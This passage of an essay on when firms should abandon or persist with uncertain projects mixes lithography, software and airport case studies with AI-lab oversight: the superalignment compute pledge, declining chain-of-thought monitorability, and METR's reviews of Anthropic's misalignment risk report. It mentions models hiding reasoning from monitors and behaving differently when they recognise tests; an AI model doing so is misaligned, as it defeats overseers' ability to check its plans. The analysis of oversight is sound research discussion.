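In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources,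 reported that month that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing it had secured by mid-2023, so the team's share would shrink to 2 percent if OpenAI's total grew tenfold. OpenAI published no schedule for handing over the computing and no figures on who used it, and the team had to compete for chips with products that earned money. The public learned that OpenAI had broken the pledge only because people left the company and talked, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in public documents that anyone can compare.

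### Relying on reasoning that people can read

Labs oversee their models partly by reading what the models write. A second model can search a reasoning model's written steps for signs of a bad plan. This takes little extra work because the text already exists, and it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the broader term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

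Reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less effective way to monitor it. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were declining, some faster than AISI, which tests models before their release, had anticipated in May. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

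Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that holds, labs' commitment to scaling conflicts with their commitment to monitoring models' written reasoning, because a lab can learn less from what its models write as pretraining improves.

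For a rough idea of when reading would stop being worth relying on, suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of bad plans that show up in the written reasoning, and 60 percent of the rest from the model's actions alone. If a share *s* of bad plans shows up, the monitor catches

0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.9 it catches 87 percent. With *s* at 0.3 it catches 69 percent, and reading adds only 9 percentage points to what the actions reveal. A lab could decide in advance how small that gain must become before it stops relying on reading. But nobody can observe *s* directly, so labs have to estimate it from staged cases, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

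If a model did serious harm after writing harmless-looking reasoning, that would probably change minds faster than any such estimate. A good substitute, such as a reliable way of reading the model's internal activity, probably would too. Without one, a lab that gave up on written reasoning would be in MIRI's position in 2020, with a doubtful method and nothing to replace it with.

A lab can keep checking its models' written reasoning for bad plans after it stops treating their absence as evidence of safety, much as Google DeepMind's team kept autoencoders as a tool after it stopped betting on them. Giving up that evidence is the harder part, because the lab would then have to find another argument for releasing its next model or delay it. A lab could also protect the method by refusing designs that reason without words, even when they are cheaper, and that commitment would be worth making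 hard to revise.

### What METR could see

METR's reviews give outsiders some way to check these judgments. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that automated research posed little risk and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that Anthropic's own models might act against its wishes in high-stakes settings. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards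 or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance won't last as the models improve.

METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (Akinai 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). For the November assessment, METR reviewed data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

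METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe their effect. OpenAI's superalignment team had no comparable outsider to do this. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, though nothing public shows that the reviews caused this. Unlike California, which could take away Cruise's permit, METR has no power to delay a model. It can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic decides how much of the evidence is published with it.

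## Which practices help a firm stop in time without stopping too early?

Around 2003, chipmakers gave up plans to print chips with 157-nanometre light and lost little by stopping. Meanwhile, they kept paying for extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which missed its dates for well over a decade but now prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. A firm that stopped every late programme would have dropped both, including the one that succeeded.

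### Why chipmakers dropped 157-nanometre light

In the early 2000s, factories printed their finest patterns with 193-nanometre light, and the industry planned to move to 157 nanometres for chips due in 2007. The new machines needed lenses made of calcium fluoride. This crystal splits light into two rays that bend by different amounts, which blurs the image. Engineers blamed stress in the crystal until they found the same effect in stress-free crystal. They could cancel it by combining lenses cut in two directions, but lens-quality crystal took about three months to make, and the programme lost 6 to 12 months.

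Intel, one of the first champions of 157 nm lithography, withdrew in May 2003. Peter Silverman, who directed the development of Intel's lithography equipment, explained the decision in *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003). To start production in 2007, Intel needed development machines by the end of 2004, and it concluded that the machines, the masks and their protective films would all be late. Silverman added that each further delay left fewer generations of chips that could use the method.

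Other firms did not follow at once. IBM and Texas Instruments still backed the method publicly, and the lens maker Schott insisted it could deliver by 2007. ASML had planned to ship its first 157-nanometre machine able to make working chips only a month before Intel left. Lin's *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (2003) cited estimates that the machine makers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* put the investment in the billions, apparently counting more companies.

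The replacement came out of a conference on 157-nanometre light. In December 2001 engineers there discussed putting a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, according to Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore’s Law*, an account published by ASML. Light has a shorter wavelength in water. At this colour the factor is about 1.44, so 193-nanometre light behaves as if its wavelength were

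193 / 1.44 ≈ 134 nanometres,

which is shorter than 157. Factories could also keep their existing masks and light-sensitive coatings. ASML's prototype produced its first images in autumn 2003, and a machine for volume production followed in 2006. By the formula λ / (2 × NA), that machine could print lines repeating every 80 nanometres. The best dry lens Intel was planning to use would have managed 104, or 84 with 157-nanometre light.

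Intel abandoned 157-nanometre lithography before the first immersion images existed, and its stated fallback was the better dry lens, which Silverman expected to work with "a narrow margin". Intel therefore did not foresee that immersion would win, but it could see that the 157-nanometre method would miss the date set by its own product schedule. *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004) reported that by August 2004 immersion was on course for manufacturing in 2007, although a Japanese consortium was still developing 157-nanometre machines. A cheaper method overtook 157-nanometre lithography, which nobody ever showed to be unworkable.

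### Why they kept paying for EUV

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986 to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe them. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes the funding that followed. Andy Grove approved $200 million of research at Intel in 1992. The US Department of Energy funded a national programme from 1994, then ended it within a few years in wider budget cuts. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it and its partners committed $250 million to the government laboratories that employed them. ASML joined two years later.

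The partners wanted a machine ready for factories in 2004. That year, Intel said it was working towards manufacturing with EUV in 2009. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. The first products came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's programme in 1997, admitted that year that it was 13 years late (Hofman, 2022, *Making EUV*).

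By 2012 ASML was short of cash. ASML (2012) announced that its biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, would contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years and pay €3.85 billion for 23 percent of its shares. The money for the shares went to ASML's other shareholders, so only about a quarter of the total paid for research. Intel promised €829 million of the research money, and ASML (2012) assigned €553 million of that to a different bet, machines for larger, 450-millimetre wafers. ASML later paused that project because customers showed little demand, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*.

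The main remaining problem was the light source, which vaporises droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. In April 2014 it still produced 10 to 15 watts, while a factory needed at least 100 and the final goal was 250, according to Nanowerk (2014). At 250 watts the machine prints 125 wafers an hour. If output rises in proportion to power, a 12.5-watt source would print about six wafers an hour. The machine cost around $120 million.

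Customers had several reasons to continue. Without EUV, each new generation of chips needed more exposures. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 with the older light. According to ASML, TSMC's co-chief operating officer gave the rising cost of each wafer as the reason for joining the 2012 programme. The three customers together contributed about €276 million a year to research, a small amount for firms that spend billions on a single factory. They could also wait, because immersion and multipatterning kept their factories competitive. Anyone could measure the remaining gap in watts.

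EUV would also stay useful for longer than 157-nanometre light. Its 13.5-nanometre wavelength leaves room for many generations, so a five-year delay destroyed much less of its value. ASML had dropped a rival method, electron projection, in 2001 partly because it thought EUV would serve more generations.

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV lithography over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*, and Nanowerk put spending by industry and governments at $15 billion to $20 billion by 2014. In October 2026 ASML reported record quarterly sales of about €11.7 billion and warned that it could not meet all the demand it expected in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

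Persistence was not enough for the methods that competed with EUV. In 1997 an industry task force ranked three of them, based on X-rays, electrons and ions, as more likely to succeed than EUV. IBM, NTT, Canon and Nikon each spent years on one or another, and all four gave up. No one in 1997 could have picked EUV from the backers' persistence alone.

### How much a missed milestone should count

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm thinks a bet has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and that it sets a milestone every year. Sound bets miss 40 percent of their milestones because engineering is hard. Dead ones miss 90 percent, since a team can sometimes pass a test with a method that will never work. After one miss, the chance that the bet is sound is

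0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives the later figures. The last column changes only one assumption and lets sound bets miss 70 percent of the time.

| Misses in a row | Chance the bet is sound, if sound bets miss 40% | Chance the bet is sound, if sound bets miss 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 54% |
| 2 | 23% | 48% |
| 3 | 12% | 41% |

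The firm in the earlier worked example needed a 40 percent chance of success to justify finishing. If sound bets miss 40 percent of the time, the firm would break even by continuing after one miss and should stop after two. If sound bets miss 70 percent of the time, it still has a slight reason to continue after three misses.

The firm therefore has to write down, before the first milestone, how much delay it expects. Once a milestone has passed, the team will say that delays are normal in this kind of work, and nobody can check whether it would have said so a year earlier. The best guide to how much delay to expect is the record of similar work. Keil and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of more than 8,000 software projects, of which only 16 percent finished on time and on budget. In a field like that, one late delivery is weak evidence of trouble. Intel had long started a new process every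 two years, so a delay of a year or more was a much stronger sign.

The table's figures also depend on misses being independent, which they seldom are. A sound programme may miss three milestones in a row because of a single component, as EUV did with its light source. Suppose that sound bets miss the first milestone 40 percent of the time, but miss 80 percent of the time after a previous miss. After three straight misses, the chance that the bet is sound is then 35 percent instead of 12 percent. A firm that counts each month of delay as independent evidence of failure will stop too early.

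A missed date alone doesn't show whether a method is failing, because some delays have other causes. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* described a contest between seven methods, including EUV, which was due in 2009. According to the article, EUV might slip to 2012 if chipmakers adopted immersion, because they would have less need of it.

### A new person in charge

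If people escalate to defend their own decisions, giving the decision to someone else should help a firm stop sooner. The best field evidence comes from banks, which must decide every year whether to admit that a borrower will not repay. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had left set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Changes on the board of directors had no such effect.

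The result supports the idea that new managers recognise losses sooner, but it doesn't show that they judge them better. A new manager gains by taking losses early, because people blame the predecessor and later results look stronger. A board may also hire someone to clean up. A bank that writes off a loan can still collect if the borrower recovers, whereas a firm that disbands an engineering team usually cannot get it back. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often new leaders cancel sound technical work. Such mistakes are hard to find, because nobody sees what a cancelled programme would have achieved. Before yields on Intel's 18A process recovered, its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, considered withholding the process from outside customers, which could have been such a mistake.

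A new leader may also let a failing project continue. The London Stock Exchange relaunched Taurus, a computer system for settling share trades, in 1989, and appointed Peter Rawlins as chief executive that November. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Rawlins doubted the project from the start but let it run for more than three years. He had no mistake of his own to defend, but his job was to restructure the exchange, and nobody had instructed him to decide whether Taurus should continue. Colleagues kept telling him that it was in good hands, and committees were already monitoring it. By the time he cancelled it in March 1993, the exchange had spent more than £80 million on it, and securities firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it.

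A less drastic version keeps the managers but has people who did not start the project review it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation instead of a laboratory and found conditional support for it. They found no support for a second recommendation, reducing the risk attached to a project's failure. The gain from separating the decisions may be modest. In the 2025 replication of Staw's experiment, people who had inherited the failing division gave it only about 17 percent less money than people who had chosen it. Reviewers in a real firm also get most of their information from the project's team, so separation works poorly unless they have other sources.

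### Rules written in advance

Stopping rules are popular, but researchers have tested them less directly than one might expect. The closest evidence is about the effect of clear information. Meyer cites a 1984 study by Northcraft and Wolf, which showed that escalation is not a problem when decision makers have clear-cut financial information. In the earlier software-marketing experiment, a standard for judging ambiguous feedback also reduced escalation. A stopping rule supplies such a standard, but both studies examined information rather than a rule that someone had to obey.

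Intel's deadline for deciding on 157-nanometre light held because it came from the date of the next chip generation, so the lithography team could not move it and suppliers could not argue that another six months would make no difference. Intel's old rule for allocating wafers had a similar advantage, because it shrank the memory business without requiring anyone to admit a mistake.

At Taurus, by contrast, the people who set the deadlines could also change them. The exchange planned to launch in October 1991, then April 1992, then May 1992, and finally May 1993. By January 1993 the press was predicting spring 1994. The exchange gave a reason for each postponement, but none of the postponements required anyone to reconsider the project. A firm may also rewrite the condition when it starts to constrain the firm, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, or loosen it earlier, as Intel may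 have done by counting its own products towards the demand for 14A. A firm can write down who may change the rule and require that person to publish the old version next to the new one. This would not prevent changes, but outsiders would see them.

A rule can also be too strict. If Intel had applied its 157-nanometre reasoning to EUV and insisted on production in 2009, it would have abandoned EUV ten years before the method succeeded. The two technologies needed different rules because delay harmed them to different degrees. A fixed date was sensible for 157-nanometre light, while EUV needed something like a minimum yearly rise in the power of the light source, with a review if the rise stopped.

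### Money in stages

Venture capitalists fund young companies in rounds and can refuse to pay for the next one. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied why they often fail to stop funding a company even when they have experience and strong incentives to make money. According to the business scholar Rita McGrath's summary in the newsletter Thought Sparks, investors become less likely to end a company for poor performance as the rounds go on, even though the expected return falls. Guler's explanations include internal politics, the wish to look good to colleagues, reluctance to admit defeat, and sunk costs.

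Part of this pattern could have an innocent explanation. Companies that reach a fifth funding round have survived four earlier decisions, so they are probably safer than new ones, and safer investments usually earn less. But lower risk would not explain why colleagues' opinions matter. McGrath, who had long advised firms to shut down uncertain projects that miss their goals, expected ordinary companies to do worse than professional investors. They probably do, since a venture fund owns shares in many companies and can lose one without much harm, while a chipmaker may have only one manufacturing process.

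A second study, Guler's *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), found that investors' experience and their distance from the company helped explain how they treated unsuccessful companies, but not how they treated successful ones. Guler concluded that signs of failure are harder to read than signs of progress. If so, a firm should decide at the start what failure will look like and have someone with experience in the field read the results.

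Staged funding can also end a sound bet that is merely slow. The earlier example assumed a perfect test, and paying for it was worth 0.69 billion on average. Suppose that the test instead fails 40 percent of sound methods. Continuing is then worth

0.3 × 0.6 × (5 − 1.7) − 0.3 ≈ 0.29 billion.

Testing first is still better than either stopping at once or spending everything, but the firm abandons two out of every five methods that would have worked. A strict test will cause more of these losses in fields where sound work is more often late.

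EUV lithography was nearly abandoned in the 1990s when the Department of Energy ended its funding, although the researchers had not failed a test and companies in the industry believed the work needed more money. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its lithography programme in 2005 after spending an estimated $1 billion over 14 years. EUV survived because Intel needed it badly enough to pay when a government agency stopped. A project with a single funder has no one else to step in, so a firm that plans to release money in stages should check whether a project failed a stage because the method doesn't work or because the budget was too small.

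### A second method

A backup helps a firm stop because the firm loses less by stopping. Intel could leave 157-nanometre light in 2003 because its 193-nanometre machines could be improved. It had no such backup at 10 nanometres. A backup also helps a firm that wants to continue. Without immersion, EUV's customers would have had to choose in 2009 between a machine that did not work and no new chips.

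Backups often lose their funding. After Intel dropped 157-nanometre light, the companies that still hoped to use it needed others to invest in calcium fluoride. Nobody did so on the necessary scale, and Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor industry ready to take 193-nanometer plunge* reported that the method "appears dead". A firm can also underfund its own backup without noticing. When the main project runs late, the obvious way to help is to transfer engineers from the backup, so the firm loses the backup just as it becomes likely to need it. A separate budget for the backup would help, as would regular tests of both methods on the same wafers or roads. Intel has tested its two printing methods for 14A against each other in much this way.

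A good backup can also slow work on the main bet. VerWey notes that the success of lithography with older wavelengths of light made EUV research less urgent in the early 2000s. That was reasonable, because EUV had become less valuable, but it means EUV's long delay was partly a choice. A firm that judges its main method by its progress has to account for how much effort it put into that method.

### Tests that the team does not run

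An outside review avoids the mum effect because it does not depend on staff to report bad news, but superiors can still ignore the result. In London, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand reviewed Taurus in August 1991 and judged it still feasible, but one of its partners was already helping to oversee the project. In late 1992 Rawlins refused the team's request for 18 more consultants and hired a different firm, Andersen Consulting. Andersen reported that, after three years of construction, parts of the system were "not designed, let alone built" and that finishing would take three more years. Rawlins expected the board to dismiss a report that Coopers disputed, so he asked Coopers to investigate again, and it largely agreed with Andersen.

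Both firms were competent, so the reviewer's independence mattered more than its expertise. Schott had a similar conflict of interest when it assured the industry that its lenses would be ready for 2007. Even an independent reviewer can be right and have no influence. In January 1997 an independent firm told California that the problems with its child-support computer system would probably never be solved. The state cancelled the system ten months later, by which time its estimated cost had risen to as much as $345 million.

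The easiest outside test to run is a practical task that anyone can score, such as detecting harmful requests, which Google DeepMind's team used to test its autoencoders. If a method's supporters say in advance that it should win, as that team did, they cannot easily call the test unfair when it loses.

### How Denver got out

Montealegre and Keil's study of Denver's new airport shows how these practices work together when a project is already in trouble. Denver added an airport-run baggage system to its plans in 1992, two years into construction, with the airport due to open in October 1993. It gave BAE Automated Systems a $175.6 million contract for a system with 3,100 automated carts that would move more than 1,000 bags a minute, two to three times as fast as a conveyor belt.

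In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags, and they saw clothes and other belongings scattered beneath the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely, but at first he stuck with the system, saying the airport would not open until the baggage system had met its milestones. This rule was set in advance, but it was a bad one because it made the opening of the whole airport depend on its least reliable part.

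The next step was to re-examine the choice. Delay was costing about $1 million a day, so every six months cost more than the entire baggage contract. Once city officials looked at the problem that way, they began asking how to open the airport instead of how to make the carts work. The third step was to look for an alternative, and an outside consultant gave them grounds to choose an ordinary system of tugs and carts. Webb ordered it in August 1994.

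Carrying out the exit was harder because United Airlines, which had put a lot of work into automated baggage handling for its own concourse, tried to block the change. Webb had not prepared United for it. After negotiations, United kept a smaller semi-automated system, and the other two concourses got the manual one. The airport opened in February 1995, close to $2 billion over budget.

City officials never said that the original decision had been a mistake. They blamed BAE and described the manual system, which most of the airport would use, as temporary and a future backup. MIT Sloan Management Review treats this as good practice, because people withdraw more easily when they can save face. But an organisation that blames its supplier may not learn why it chose the system. In London, by contrast, Rawlins told the board that he would take the blame himself, and he resigned on the day it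 cancelled Taurus. He says he had already planned to leave at the end of that year, so he gave up less than most managers would.
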